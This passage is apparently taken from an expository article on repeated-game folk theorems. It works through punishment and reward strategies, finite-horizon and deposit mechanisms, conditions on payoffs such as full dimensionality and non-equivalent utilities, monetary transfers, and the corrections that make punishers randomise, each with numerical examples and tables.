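| Periods of reward R | Lowest δ at which all punishers comply |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.886 |
| 3 | 0.774 |
| 5 | 0.701 |
| 10 | 0.670 |
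| Permanent | 0.667 |

At these discount factors, nearly all of the value of a permanent bonus comes from its first ten periods. A small bonus has to last much longer. Demeze-Jouatsa (2018), in *A note on "Necessary and sufficient conditions for the perfect finite horizon folk theorem"*, calculates the lengths of punishment and reward for a game in which Smith's strategies give punishers a bonus of 0.1 a period. Under cautious assumptions about what a punisher could gain by refusing to punish, four periods of punishment require 86 periods of reward.

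Demeze-Jouatsa's main point is that Smith's strategies can fail when two players always want the same outcomes. In the example, one of these players can get 2 a period during what should be her punishment, compared with 1.5 on the agreed path, so she gains by repeatedly provoking the punishment. Smith's theorem is still correct, and Demeze-Jouatsa proves it with different strategies.

### Games with a known last period

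A reward of any length requires future periods in which to give it. Suppose the three players know that they will play exactly 100 times. In period 100, nothing they do can affect later payoffs, so everyone idles. In period 99, they know that everyone will idle next whatever happens, so they idle then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so no one ever helps, and no one would harm a player for failing to help.

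The argument depends on the last period having only one equilibrium. Ray gives an example with two players and two periods. The last period has a good equilibrium, worth 4 to each player, and a bad one, worth 1. In the first period they can get 5 each by cooperating, but either could get 6 by cheating. They agree to play the good equilibrium if both have cooperated and the bad one otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 5 + 4δ and cheating is worth 6 + δ, so they cooperate if δ is at least 1/3. The threat is credible because the bad outcome is also an equilibrium of the last period.

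*Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) builds a folk theorem on this idea. Under weak conditions, for any feasible payoffs above the minmax levels, a long enough game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium whose average payoffs come as close to them as one likes. The main condition is that each player gets different payoffs in different equilibria of the stage game. The game ends with a stretch of stage-game equilibria. If a player has deviated, the players repeat the equilibrium that is worst for her. Otherwise, they include equilibria that are good for her.

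In their later synthesis of folk theorems, Benoît and Krishna use ordinary punishments and rewards while enough time is left to repay the punishers, and rely on the final stretch only after that. Suppose the three-player game led into such a stretch, with T = 1 and no discounting. A punisher with three periods left before the stretch begins gets −2 + 5 + 5 = 8 if she complies and 4 + 0 + 3 = 7 if she refuses, so the usual bonus is enough. With two periods left, she gets 3 if she complies and 4 if she refuses, so the bonus is no longer enough.

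In those two periods, the incentive not to deviate has to come from the final stretch. In Benoît and Krishna's proof, each player must stand to lose more in that stretch than they could possibly gain by deviating before it. Payoffs in this game range from −6 to 6, so a player can gain at most 12 per period, or 24 over the two periods, and a potential loss of more than 24 is enough. Nine periods in which a player receives either 4 or 1, depending on which equilibrium is played, would put 27 at stake. Nine periods would be enough whether the game before them lasted 50 periods or 5,000, so they hardly affect average payoffs in a long game.

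Smith showed that not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs at the outset. In one of his examples, only player 3 has them. The others can use the choice between her two equilibria to make her play an otherwise unattractive action shortly before the end. That changes what player 2 gets in equilibrium, so player 2 also has something to lose, and players 2 and 3 can then change what player 1 gets. Because each step takes time, player 2's equilibrium payoff without discounting can vary only if the game lasts at least 5 periods, and player 1's only if it lasts at least 19.

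If this process reaches everyone, the folk theorem holds, at least in games where no two players always want the same outcomes. Any player it does not reach gets her stage-game equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, no matter how long the game lasts. The process can't start in the three-player game, because the only equilibrium is idling, which gives everyone a payoff of 4.

Uncertainty about the other players can provide the missing stake. In Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 paper, each player has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning that she will carry out punishments near the end that a rational player would not. Benoît and Krishna need such players only in the final periods, and suggest "senility" as a better word. In their version, a player of this type is indifferent among all outcomes, so she loses nothing by punishing.

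### Deposits that players get back at the end

Deposits can also give players something to lose. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) adds a neutral intermediary to a game of known length. After each period, every player sees what the others did and decides whether to pay a deposit of a size fixed in advance. The intermediary returns the deposits without interest when the game ends, except to the first player who deviated, who gets nothing back. Failing to pay a deposit counts as a deviation. After a deviation, the players stop making deposits and switch to the stage-game equilibrium that is worst for the deviator.

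Deposits cost a player something because she has to wait for her money. But if she pays a constant amount c each period, the present value of all her payments is at most c/(1−δ), however long the game lasts, while the sum she gets back grows with every payment. A long series of small deposits can therefore build up a large stake at a small cost. Salizzoni and colleagues use this to prove their main theorem. If the threat of returning to a stage-game equilibrium can sustain a path of play with some margin in the infinitely repeated game, deposits can sustain the same path in a long enough finite game.

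Constant deposits are simple but wasteful, because money paid early is tied up for longer. The cheapest schedule collects deposits as late as the players' incentives allow. Suppose the three players meet three times, with δ = 0.9, and want to help one another every time. Each gets 5 a period if they all help. A player who idles gets 6 in that period and 4 in each period after it. She will help in the last period only if she has at least 1 on deposit by then. But if the whole deposit were due after the second period, she would rather idle in that period and keep her money. Under the cheapest schedule, she pays 0.2 after the first period and 0.8 after the second, and gets 1 back after the third. Waiting to get the money back costs her 0.11 in present value.

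Salizzoni and colleagues find that games of two or three periods are long enough for most of the versions of the prisoner's dilemma they take from earlier studies. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. The stake must at least equal what a player could gain by defecting in the last period, and this minimum does not depend on δ or the length of the game.

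The theorem relies on the threat of returning to a stage-game equilibrium, so in the three-player game it covers (5, 5, 5) but not (3, 5, 5), which only the threat of harm can sustain. Salizzoni and colleagues show that deposits can support punishments that are not stage-game equilibria, though they use this to make punishments milder, with some players in a public goods game continuing to contribute after one has defected. The same method could in principle support harsher punishments. Harming a deviator costs 6, so a player with more than 6 on deposit would rather harm the deviator in the last period than lose her deposit, provided that the intermediary could see whether she had done so and had committed to keeping the deposit if she had not.

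## When the game leaves room for a bonus

In the three-player game, the punished player becomes the helper and gets 3, while her punishers get 5. In some games no such arrangement exists, because whatever benefits a punisher also benefits the punished player.

### Full dimensionality

Fudenberg and Maskin's strategies need a reward vector for each player that gives a bonus to everyone but her. To guarantee that such vectors exist, Theorem 2 of their 1986 paper assumes *full dimensionality*, meaning that the set of feasible payoff vectors above the minmax levels has as many dimensions as there are players. The set must therefore have an area when there are two players and a volume when there are three.

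A payoff set with positive volume contains a ball, and from its centre the players can move their payoffs a little in any direction, including one that raises everyone's payoff except the deviator's. With n players, raising n − 1 payoffs by ρ is a move of length ρ√(n−1), so it stays inside the ball if ρ is less than the radius divided by √(n−1). Positive volume therefore guarantees a bonus, but the bonus may be very small because the ball may be very small.

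The three-player game meets the condition if it has four feasible payoff vectors, all above 0, that do not lie in one plane. If everyone helps, the payoffs are (5, 5, 5). If one player idles while the other two help, she gets 6 and they get 4 each, which gives (6, 4, 4), (4, 6, 4) and (4, 4, 6). These three vectors form a triangle in the plane where payoffs add up to 14, and (5, 5, 5) lies outside that plane because its payoffs add up to 15. The four vectors are therefore the corners of a solid, and the players can reach any point inside it by mixing the four outcomes.

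If the players choose each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time, everyone gets 4.75. To reward players 2 and 3 but not player 1, they can choose (5, 5, 5) three quarters of the time, (4, 6, 4) and (4, 4, 6) an eighth of the time each, and never choose (6, 4, 4). Players 2 and 3 then get 5 each, a bonus of 0.25, while player 1 still gets 4.75.

### Three players with identical payoffs

Example 3 in the 1986 paper shows what can go wrong without full dimensionality. Three players each choose A or B. If all three make the same choice, everyone gets 1, and otherwise everyone gets 0. The feasible payoff vectors form a line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1).

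Each player's minmax level is 0, because if player 2 chooses A and player 3 chooses B, player 1 gets 0 whatever she does. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that no subgame-perfect equilibrium has an average payoff below 1/4 at any δ below 1. If the folk theorem held for this game, patient players could sustain an average payoff of, say, 0.1 each.

In a single period, whatever the players do, at least one of them can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/4 by changing her action. Two of the three players must either both choose A with probability at least 1/2 or both choose B with probability at least 1/2. If they both favor A in this sense, the third player can choose A too, and all three match with probability at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If they both favor B, she can choose B and get the same bound.

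Now let m be the lowest average payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and consider an equilibrium that pays m. (If payoffs only come arbitrarily close to m, the same argument works in the limit.) Some player can get at least 1/4 in the first period by deviating. The play that follows is also an equilibrium, so it gives her at least m. Since she must not gain by deviating,

m ≥ (1−δ)/4 + δm

which simplifies to m ≥ 1/4.

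The bound is exact. If everyone chooses A with probability 1/2, all three match with probability 1/4 and no player can do better by changing her action, so repeating this forever is an equilibrium with a payoff of 1/4. If players cannot randomise, two of the three must make the same choice, and the third can always get 1 by joining them. The same argument then gives m ≥ 1, so full coordination in every period is the only equilibrium outcome.

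Suppose players 2 and 3 try to punish player 1 by choosing A and B respectively. If player 1 chooses A, player 3 can end the punishment by switching to A, which gives everyone a payoff of 1. The others could promise player 3 a bonus for staying with B, but player 1 would receive the same bonus. They cannot punish player 3 for switching without punishing themselves, and one of them could end that punishment in the same way.

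Without discounting, the theorems of Aumann and Shapley and of Rubinstein cover this game, and players can sustain payoffs of 0.1 each. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a discontinuity at δ = 1, because players who discount at all, however patient, cannot get below 1/4.

### When no two players want the same things

The argument does not require full dimensionality. Suppose three players divide 12 among themselves in every period, in any way they like. All payoff vectors lie in one plane, so full dimensionality fails. The players can still follow player 1's punishment with (2, 5, 5), player 2's with (5, 2, 5) and player 3's with (5, 5, 2), which gives every punisher a bonus of 3.

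Abreu and colleagues replace full dimensionality with a condition they call *non-equivalent utilities*. Two players have equivalent utilities if one player's payoff is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. Such rescaling does not affect a player's choices, so the two players rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, in the same way. The folk theorem holds if no two players have equivalent utilities. Comparing players in pairs is enough because an equilibrium has to deter only one player at a time from refusing to punish one deviator.

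The proof builds a separate reward vector for each player. Any two players whose utilities are not equivalent disagree about some pair of feasible payoff vectors, provided neither is indifferent among all outcomes. Abreu and colleagues collect one such pair for every two players. For each player, they then rank all the collected vectors from her worst to her best and take a weighted average, with the largest weight on her worst vector and the smallest on her best. They use the same list of weights for every player.

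The vectors (6, 4, 4), (4, 6, 4) and (4, 4, 6) can serve as an example. Each favours one player and none singles out a player for a low payoff, but any two players disagree about two of them. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and ties broken arbitrarily, the averages are:

| Vector built for | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 4.33 | 5 | 4.67 |
| Player 2 | 5 | 4.33 | 4.67 |
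| Player 3 | 5 | 4.67 | 4.33 |

Each player always gets less from her own vector than from anyone else's. Her own vector puts the largest weights on the vectors that are worst for her, and no other assignment of the same weights can give her less. The other players' vectors give her strictly more because their rankings differ from hers.

These vectors may be far from the payoffs the players want to sustain, and may even give some player less than her minmax level. Abreu and colleagues therefore put most of the weight on the agreed payoffs, a little on the feasible vector that is worst for the deviator, to bring her below her agreed payoff, and even less on the vector from the table. The result stays above 0 and keeps the differences between players, though it may shrink them greatly.

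The condition of non-equivalent utilities is also nearly necessary for the folk theorem. A player's lowest attainable payoff is the least she gets in any feasible payoff vector that gives every player at least their minmax payoff. Abreu and colleagues prove that the folk theorem requires the condition in any game where no two players can be held to their lowest attainable payoffs at the same time.

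Suppose the folk theorem holds in such a game and players are patient. Player 1's worst equilibrium must then bring her close to her lowest attainable payoff, so the first period's actions must leave her no reply that pays much more than that. The same actions cannot also hold player 2 to her lowest payoff, so player 2 has a reply that pays her more in that period, and she would get at least her worst equilibrium payoff afterwards. To deter that reply, player 1's worst equilibrium must give player 2 more than player 2's worst equilibrium does. By the same argument, player 1 does better in player 2's worst equilibrium than in her own. The players therefore rank the two equilibria in opposite ways, so their utilities cannot be equivalent.

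Shared interests need not prevent credible punishment if the players can punish several players at once. Suppose that in Fudenberg and Maskin's example everyone got 0, instead of 1, when all three chose B. The players' payoffs would still be identical, but no single player could gain by deviating when all three chose B. The threat to choose B forever would therefore be credible and could sustain any payoff above 0.

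### What players with shared interests can sustain

Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, dispenses with the condition on utilities and raises the minmax level instead. The *effective minmax level* of player i is

min over a of [ max over j in N(i) of ( max over aⱼ of uᵢ(aⱼ, a₋ⱼ) ) ]

Here a is a list of actions, one for each player, and a₋ⱼ is that list without player j's action. N(i) is the group of players, including i, whose utilities are equivalent to player i's. For each list, one member of the group may switch to another action, choosing the switch that is best for the group. The effective minmax level is the lowest payoff player i can get after such a switch. If nobody shares player i's interests, only she can switch, and the formula gives her ordinary minmax level.

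Wen proved that no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a player less than her effective minmax level, and that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above it. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example the level is 1/4, or 1 if players cannot randomise.

Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, gives a two-player example in which both players always get the same payoff:

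| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses U | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 chooses D | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1 by choosing R. But player 2 can always get at least 2 by choosing L, and player 1 then gets at least 2 as well. The effective minmax level is 2 for both. This rules out no payoffs that the ordinary minmax levels allow, because player 2's ordinary level is already 2. Benoît and Krishna report Wen's proof that the effective level never rules out additional payoffs in a two-player game. With three players it can, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's example, where every ordinary minmax level is 0.

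In Benoît and Krishna's version of the proof, players with equivalent utilities share one reward vector, so they get no bonus for punishing one another. They don't need one, because when a member of this group is held to her effective minmax level, no other member can gain by switching actions. Players outside the group may have to sacrifice payoff to punish her, and they do get a bonus.

These results assume that everyone moves at the same time. If the two players in Yoon's example take turns changing their actions, their effective minmax level rises from 2 to 3, the best payoff in the game. From D and R, player 2 can switch to L, and player 1 can then switch to U while L is still in place. Yoon shows that if no two players have equivalent utilities, turn-taking cannot raise the least that patient players must receive above the ordinary minmax levels.

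### Why two players need no bonus

In a two-player game, the folk theorem holds without any condition on the payoffs, because the players can punish any deviation by minmaxing each other for T periods, restarting the T periods if either player fails to do so.

Let w be a player's payoff in a period of mutual minmaxing and v her payoff on the agreed path. At the start of the punishment she expects an average of

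p = (1−δ^T)w + δ^T v

If she refuses, she gets at most 0 now and faces the same prospect a period later, so refusing is worth at most δp. She therefore complies if p is at least 0. To deter cheating, p must also be far enough below v. Fudenberg and Maskin show that for δ close to 1 there is always a T that satisfies both requirements.

The C and D game that defeated the ladder of punishments provides an example. Both players get 1 if both choose C and −1 if both choose D. Suppose a public random draw tells them to choose C three quarters of the time and D otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1/2 each. If either deviates, both choose D for one period and then return to the agreed path. At the start of this punishment each expects

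p = −(1−δ) + δ/2 = 3δ/2 − 1

which is at least 0 if δ is at least 2/3.

On the agreed path, a player can gain only by choosing C when both should choose D, which earns her an extra 1 in that period. The punishment lowers her payoff by 3/2 in the next period, so it deters her if 3δ/2 is at least 1, which again requires δ to be at least 2/3. With the ladder, no δ below 1 was enough. Mutual minmaxing is credible because the punisher is being punished too, and refusing to minmax only prolongs the punishment.

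The three players with identical payoffs cannot use this method, because one of them can always secure 1/4.

### Paying the punishers in money

If players can pay one another, they can create a bonus even where the game itself has no room for one. A payment lowers one player's payoff and raises another's, so no two players have equivalent utilities once payments are possible. Goldlücke and Kranz (2011), in *Infinitely Repeated Games with Public Monitoring and Monetary Transfers*, point out that the folk theorem then holds in games that violate the condition of Abreu and colleagues. Unlike deposits, the payments need no intermediary, but they are voluntary, so each player must prefer paying to what happens if she doesn't.

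A fine can also replace most of the punishment. In Goldlücke and Kranz (2015), *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, a player who deviates can pay a fine equal to the loss she would have suffered from the punishment. If she pays, everyone immediately returns to the agreed path. If she refuses, the others punish her for one period and then give her another chance to pay. In the three-player game, player 1 would pay players 2 and 3 after failing to help, and they would harm her only if she did not pay.

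The players must still be willing to punish someone who does not pay. Suppose a player gets u on average in normal play and v if the others start to punish her. The most she will pay to avoid that punishment is δ(u − v)/(1−δ). Goldlücke and Kranz (2011) show that, when everyone sees all actions and nobody randomises, a plan works if the sum of these amounts over all players is at least the sum of what each could gain by deviating in a single period. This condition must hold both in normal play and during each punishment.

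In the three-player game, everyone helping gives a total of 15, and harm can hold each player to 0, so the players are together willing to pay up to 15δ/(1−δ). In normal play each could gain 1 by idling, a total of 3. During a punishment the two punishers could each gain 6, a total of 12. The condition is therefore

15δ/(1−δ) ≥ 12

or δ of at least 4/9. The players can then use payments at the start of the game to divide the total of 15 in any way that leaves nobody below 0. The bonus without money required δ of at least 2/3 to sustain (3, 5, 5).

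The same rule applies to the example with identical payoffs. Payoffs total 3 when everyone matches. During a punishment, only the player who could match the other two can gain, and she gains 1. The condition is therefore 3δ/(1−δ) ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least 1/4. Player 1 can then average 0.1 while the others share the remaining 2.9, which was impossible without money at any δ below 1.

Only the totals matter because a player with a strong incentive to comply can pay one whose incentive is weak. In an example from the 2015 paper, two players get 4 and 2 in each period by cooperating. The first could get 5 by defecting once, but would then get 0 in every later period. The second could get 6, then 1 in every later period. Without payments, the first player cooperates if δ is at least 0.2, but the second needs δ of at least 0.8. If the first pays the second 1.5/δ in every period after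 the first, both cooperate if δ is at least 0.5.

These results assume that everyone sees the payments, that a unit of money is worth the same to a player however much she has, and that nobody runs out of it. The last assumption can be hard to meet. In the game with identical payoffs at δ = 0.9, holding a player to an average of 0 may require her to pay 9, nine times what she gets in a period of normal play. Goldlücke and Kranz consider the assumptions reasonable for many firms and countries. They cite the citric acid and lysine cartels, whose members had to buy from their competitors if they sold more than their quotas.

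A fine also requires the other players to know that someone has deviated. If minmaxing a player requires a punisher to randomise, the others see her action but not the probabilities she used. Goldlücke and Kranz note that there is then no clear deviation to fine.

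## Making punishers randomise as prescribed

Some punishments work only if the deviator cannot predict them. Suppose that, in a different game, a deviator keeps her goods in one of two warehouses and a punisher can raid one warehouse each period. The deviator gets −1 if the punisher raids the warehouse that holds the goods, and 1 if the punisher raids the empty one. If the punisher always raids the same warehouse, the deviator uses the other and gets 1 every period. If the punisher raids each with probability 1/2, the deviator expects 0 wherever she puts her goods. The deviator's minmax level is 0 if the punisher can randomise and 1 if the punisher can't.

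Now suppose that one warehouse is near the punisher and the other is far away. The punisher gets −1 from a near raid and −3 from a far one, whatever the deviator does. She could stay at home and get 0, but the others would see this and punish her. If she stopped randomising between the raids, however, they couldn't tell from a single raid, because both raids are *permitted actions*, meaning actions that she is supposed to choose with positive probability.

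A flat bonus gives the punisher a reason to raid a warehouse but not to choose the far one. She gets v′ + ρ in the reward phase after either raid, and raiding the near warehouse saves her 2. The deviator can work this out and will keep her goods in the far warehouse. She then gets 1 in each period of her punishment, which makes her better off than before she cheated if she was getting less than 1 on the agreed path.

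### Cancelling the difference between actions

A player is willing to randomise between two actions only if she expects the same total payoff from both. Fudenberg and Maskin achieve this by making the punisher's reward depend on what she did during the punishment. In the version from their 1991 paper, Fudenberg and Maskin replace the reward v′ + ρ with v′ + ρ − z, where

z = r(1−δ^T)/δ^T

Here r is the discounted average payoff that the punisher actually received over the T periods of punishment. If punishing hurt her, r and z are both negative and her reward goes up. If she gained from punishing, her reward goes down.

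With the same weights as before, her average payoff at the start of the punishment phase is

(1−δ^T)r + δ^T(v′ + ρ − z) = (1−δ^T)r + δ^T(v′ + ρ) − (1−δ^T)r = δ^T(v′ + ρ)

The terms in r cancel, so she gets the same average payoff whichever permitted actions she chooses. The line in the 1991 paper that checks this has a plus sign before z, which must be a misprint because the paper defines the reward with z subtracted. With a plus sign, the terms in r would add up to 2(1−δ^T)r, and the punisher's choice of actions would affect her average payoff twice as much as it would without a correction.

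In the warehouse game, let T = 1, δ = 0.9, v′ = 3 and ρ = 2. The factor (1−δ^T)/δ^T is then 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. After a near raid r is −1, so the punisher's reward rises by 0.111, from 5 to 5.111. After a far raid r is −3, so her reward rises by 0.333, to 5.333. The far raid therefore earns her 0.222 more in every later period. At the time of the raid, this is worth 0.222 × 0.9/0.1 = 2, which exactly offsets the extra 2 she loses by going to the far warehouse.

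If the punishment lasts longer, the order of the raids matters too. With T = 2, a near raid followed by a far one raises the reward by 0.457. A far raid followed by a near one raises it by 0.481, because the far raid's larger cost comes earlier and so weighs more.

The correction leaves the punisher indifferent between the warehouses, so she has no positive reason to raid each half the time and would be just as content to always raid the near one. For an equilibrium, it is enough that she cannot gain by departing from the prescribed probabilities and that the deviator, who expects the punisher to follow them, cannot gain by moving her goods. The correction applies only to permitted actions. If the punisher does anything else, the others can see it and punish her as they would any other deviator.

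### The 1986 and 1991 versions

The idea first appeared, in a slightly different form, as Theorem 5 of the 1986 paper. There, Fudenberg and Maskin compare each permitted action with the one that gives the punisher the lowest payoff. In the reward phase, they subtract whatever she can expect to gain by choosing an action with a higher payoff. In the warehouse game, a far raid would leave the reward at 5, and a near raid would lower it by 2 × 0.111 = 0.222.

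| | Payoff from the raid | Reward, 1986 version | Reward, 1991 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near raid | −1 | 4.778 | 5.111 |
| Far raid | −3 | 5 | 5.333 |
| Average from the start, after either raid | | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The gap between the two rewards is 0.222 in both versions, and it makes the punisher indifferent. The versions differ in whether she bears the loss from punishing. In the 1986 version, she always ends up as if she had chosen the permitted action with the lowest payoff for her. In the 1991 version, she is fully compensated, as if her payoff from punishing had been 0 each period. Full compensation makes her more willing to punish, but it requires outcomes that give her more than v′ + ρ.

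The two corrections also differ in which payoff they use. The 1986 correction uses the payoff a punisher could expect from her action, while the 1991 correction uses the payoff she received, which may depend on what the target and the other punishers happened to do in the same period. Under the 1991 correction, she remains indifferent even if she learns in advance what another punisher will do. Under the 1986 correction she might not, since her expected payoffs would then differ from those used to calculate the correction.

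Either way, the corrected rewards must be feasible and must still leave each punisher better off than if she had been the target. Both conditions are easy to meet when the punishment has a fixed length, because z approaches 0 as δ approaches 1. For a one-period punishment, the factor multiplying r is 0.111 at δ = 0.9 and 0.010 at δ = 0.99.

In the 1991 strategies, however, punishments get longer as δ rises, keeping δ^T near some number x below 1, so the factor stays near (1−x)/x no matter how patient the players are. Fudenberg and Maskin make the factor small by reducing ε, the amount by which a player's continuation payoff may fall short of its target. With v′ = 3 and ε = 0.3, x is about 0.9, and a punisher whose r is −3 needs an extra 0.333 a period. With ε = 0.03, x is about 0.99, and she needs only about 0.03.

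Two-player games need another method, because their punishments end with a return to the agreed path instead of a bonus. The 1986 paper only sketches this method. While the players minmax each other, a player who chooses a costly permitted action gets a small chance that both will switch to an equilibrium of the stage game.

### Rewards that must be exact

A reward that is only approximately right does not work. If the players round the two rewards in the warehouse game to 5.11 and 5.33, the gap is 0.22 instead of 0.222, slightly too little to make up for the longer trip. The punisher will then raid the near warehouse every time, just as she would with no correction.

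In Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 paper, the players could produce any reward exactly with a public lottery. To give a punisher an expected payoff of 5.111 from outcomes that pay her 4 and 6, they would choose the outcome that pays 6 with probability 0.556 in each period. Fudenberg and Maskin said that their results would still hold approximately without lotteries, but in 1991 they called this claim misleading. If the players could only approximate the rewards, the 1986 method would not establish even an approximate folk theorem for punishments that require unobserved randomisation.

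They therefore showed how to produce exact rewards from a fixed sequence of actions. Their Lemma 1, which Sylvain Sorin had proved earlier, applies to a stage game with m *pure action profiles* (possible combinations of the players' actions). If δ is above 1 − 1/m, each feasible payoff vector has a fixed sequence of these profiles that produces it exactly.

The proof is constructive. The payoff vector is written as a weighted average of the profiles' payoffs, which gives each profile a target weight. Period t has weight (1−δ)δ^(t−1) in a player's average payoff. In each period, the players choose the profile whose accumulated weight is furthest below its target, and that period's weight is added to the profile's total.

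Choosing the profile with the largest shortfall in each period never overshoots a target if 1−δ is below 1/m. At the start of period t, the m shortfalls add up to δ^(t−1), so the largest is at least δ^(t−1)/m. The period's weight, (1−δ)δ^(t−1), is smaller than this. The total shortfall shrinks towards 0 over time, so every profile ends up with exactly its target weight.

The table shows how the sequences begin if two outcomes are available, which pay the punisher 4 and 6, and δ is 0.9.

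| | Reward | Target weight of the outcome that pays 6 | First seven payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a near raid | 5.111 | 0.556 | 6, 6, 4, 6, 4, 4, 6 |
| After a far raid | 5.333 | 0.667 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 4, 6, 4 |

Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, attributes to Sorin a version of the bound that requires δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of players. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, gives Sorin's condition as δ ≥ 1/n, which cannot be right. With ten players it would allow δ = 0.1, but then the first period makes up 90 per cent of the discounted average, so no sequence could give two outcomes equal weight. The error does not affect Benso's main result, which is about values of δ close to 1.

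A sequence with the right average can still let a player's continuation payoff fall too low partway through. After the four 6s in the second row of the table, the punisher's continuation payoff falls from 5.333 to 4.98. In another game, a drop like this could take some player's continuation payoff below 0, and she would rather deviate than wait for better periods.

Lemma 2 of the 1991 paper prevents this by applying the same method to short cycles instead of single periods. To produce 5.111, the players could use one six-period cycle with three 6s and three 4s, which averages about 5 if δ is near 1, and another with four 6s and two 4s, which averages about 5.33. Both averages are close to 5.111, so any sequence of these cycles stays close to it. For any ε and all sufficiently high δ, the players can produce the exact payoffs while keeping every continuation payoff within ε of them.

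The lemma also has to provide a single lower limit on δ that works for all the payoff vectors the players might need. The rewards depend on δ because z does. If each reward had its own limit, raising δ to meet it would change the reward, which might then have a higher limit, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin avoid this circularity by showing that finitely many limits cover all vectors in which every player gets at least ε, so the highest of these limits works for all of them.

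### Telling the others what a punisher did

The players need to know what each punisher did, because their own actions in the reward phase depend on it. So far, every player has observed every action. In Laclau's model, the players are linked in a network, and each player's payoff depends only on her own action and those of her neighbours. She observes only that payoff, but the players can send one another messages, which don't directly affect payoffs.

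During a punishment, every player publicly announces her action as she takes it. An earlier announcement would warn the deviator. If she heard "near" before moving her goods, she would put them in the far warehouse. In Laclau's model, she has already chosen her own action by the time the message arrives.

A punisher has a reason to lie, because she gains 0.222 in every later period if she raids the near warehouse and announces a far raid. Laclau assumes that a player's payoff always changes when any one neighbour's action changes and all other actions stay the same. A punisher's neighbours can therefore check the announced actions against the payoffs they received, and they report a deviation if the two do not match. They also report one if a punisher announces an action that she was not permitted to take.

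A punisher could also privately tell the target her next action. To guard against this, Laclau's strategies assign the target a fixed action for the whole punishment. If the target acts on the tip, her neighbours notice and her punishment starts again. Sometimes the players have to minmax two neighbours at once, and these two must also punish each other. Laclau then adjusts their later payoffs for what each actually received, as in the 1991 paper, so neither benefits from learning the other's plans.

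Benso studies networks in which players see their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to neighbours. Nobody announces her own actions during the punishment. In the first period of the reward phase, each player sends her neighbours a record of what she saw the punishers among them do, and the players then pass these records through the network. The records reach the target too late to be of use.

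The disadvantage is that the players can't adjust a punisher's reward until the records have reached everyone. If that takes L periods, the correction has to be larger to offset the extra discounting, and z becomes r(1−δ^T)/δ^(T+L). With δ = 0.9 and a delay of six periods, the increases of 0.111 and 0.333 in the warehouse game become 0.209 and 0.627.

### A correction that fits only one discount factor

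The most serious objection to the correction is that it depends on the exact value of δ. Suppose the players calculate the rewards for δ = 0.9, but the punisher's true discount factor is different. The table shows her average payoff from each raid if the rewards stay at 5.111 and 5.333.

| True δ | Near raid | Far raid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4.194 | 4.083 | near better by 0.111 |
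| 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | none |
| 0.95 | 4.806 | 4.917 | far better by 0.111 |

A more patient punisher cares more about the higher reward and always raids the far warehouse, while a less patient one always raids the near warehouse. In both cases the deviator can get 1 a period by using the other warehouse. A smaller error weakens the punisher's preference, but she still acts on it every time. The flat bonus, by contrast, works for a range of discount factors.

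Nobody is likely to know a player's discount factor exactly. It may depend on future interest rates, or on how long the players think their relationship will last. A player may also represent a group, such as a firm or a political party, whose members are not equally patient, in which case no single correction would make them all indifferent.

*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* proves that no redesign of the reward can solve this problem. Its Proposition 1 shows that if a strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ, then whenever a player randomises, all the actions she might choose must give her the same expected payoff in the current period. The paper calls this *myopic indifference*.

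To see why, take two actions between which a player randomises, and subtract the expected payoffs that follow one from those that follow the other. The difference in total payoff is

f(δ) = c₀ + c₁δ + c₂δ² + …

where c₀ is the difference in the current period, c₁ the difference one period later, and so on. The player must be indifferent at every δ in some interval, so f has to be 0 throughout that interval. A power series that is 0 on a whole interval has only zero coefficients, so c₀ must be 0.

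In the warehouse game, c₀ is 2 and every later coefficient is −0.222, because the near raid saves the player 2 now and lowers her payoff by 0.222 in every later period. So f is 0 at δ = 0.9 and nowhere else between 0 and 1. More complicated rewards could make f equal to 0 at several values of δ, but never at every value in an interval. The result also requires c₁, c₂ and all later coefficients to be 0 as well as c₀, so a player's expected payoffs in later periods can't depend on which of her permitted actions she took. This rules out any correction of the kind Fudenberg and Maskin use.

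Some randomised punishments still work without correction. If both raids gave the punisher the same immediate payoff, for example, the punisher would be myopically indifferent between them. The paper therefore defines a weaker minmax level, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player when everyone who randomises is myopically indifferent. This level is at least the ordinary minmax level and at most the level that the punishers can enforce without randomising. It is also no higher than the player's worst payoff in an equilibrium of the stage game.

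The paper's Example 1 shows that all three minmax levels can differ. Player 2 punishes player 1 and can choose L, M or R. The following payoffs for player 1 produce the levels in the example:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Up | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Down | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose that player 2 gets 1 from R and 0 from L or M, whatever player 1 does. The harshest punishment is to choose L and R with probability 1/2 each, which holds player 1 to 1/2. But R gives player 2 more than L does, so she is myopically indifferent only between L and M. By choosing L with probability 3/4 and M with probability 1/4, she can hold player 1 to 3/4. Without randomising, the best she can do is hold player 1 to 1.

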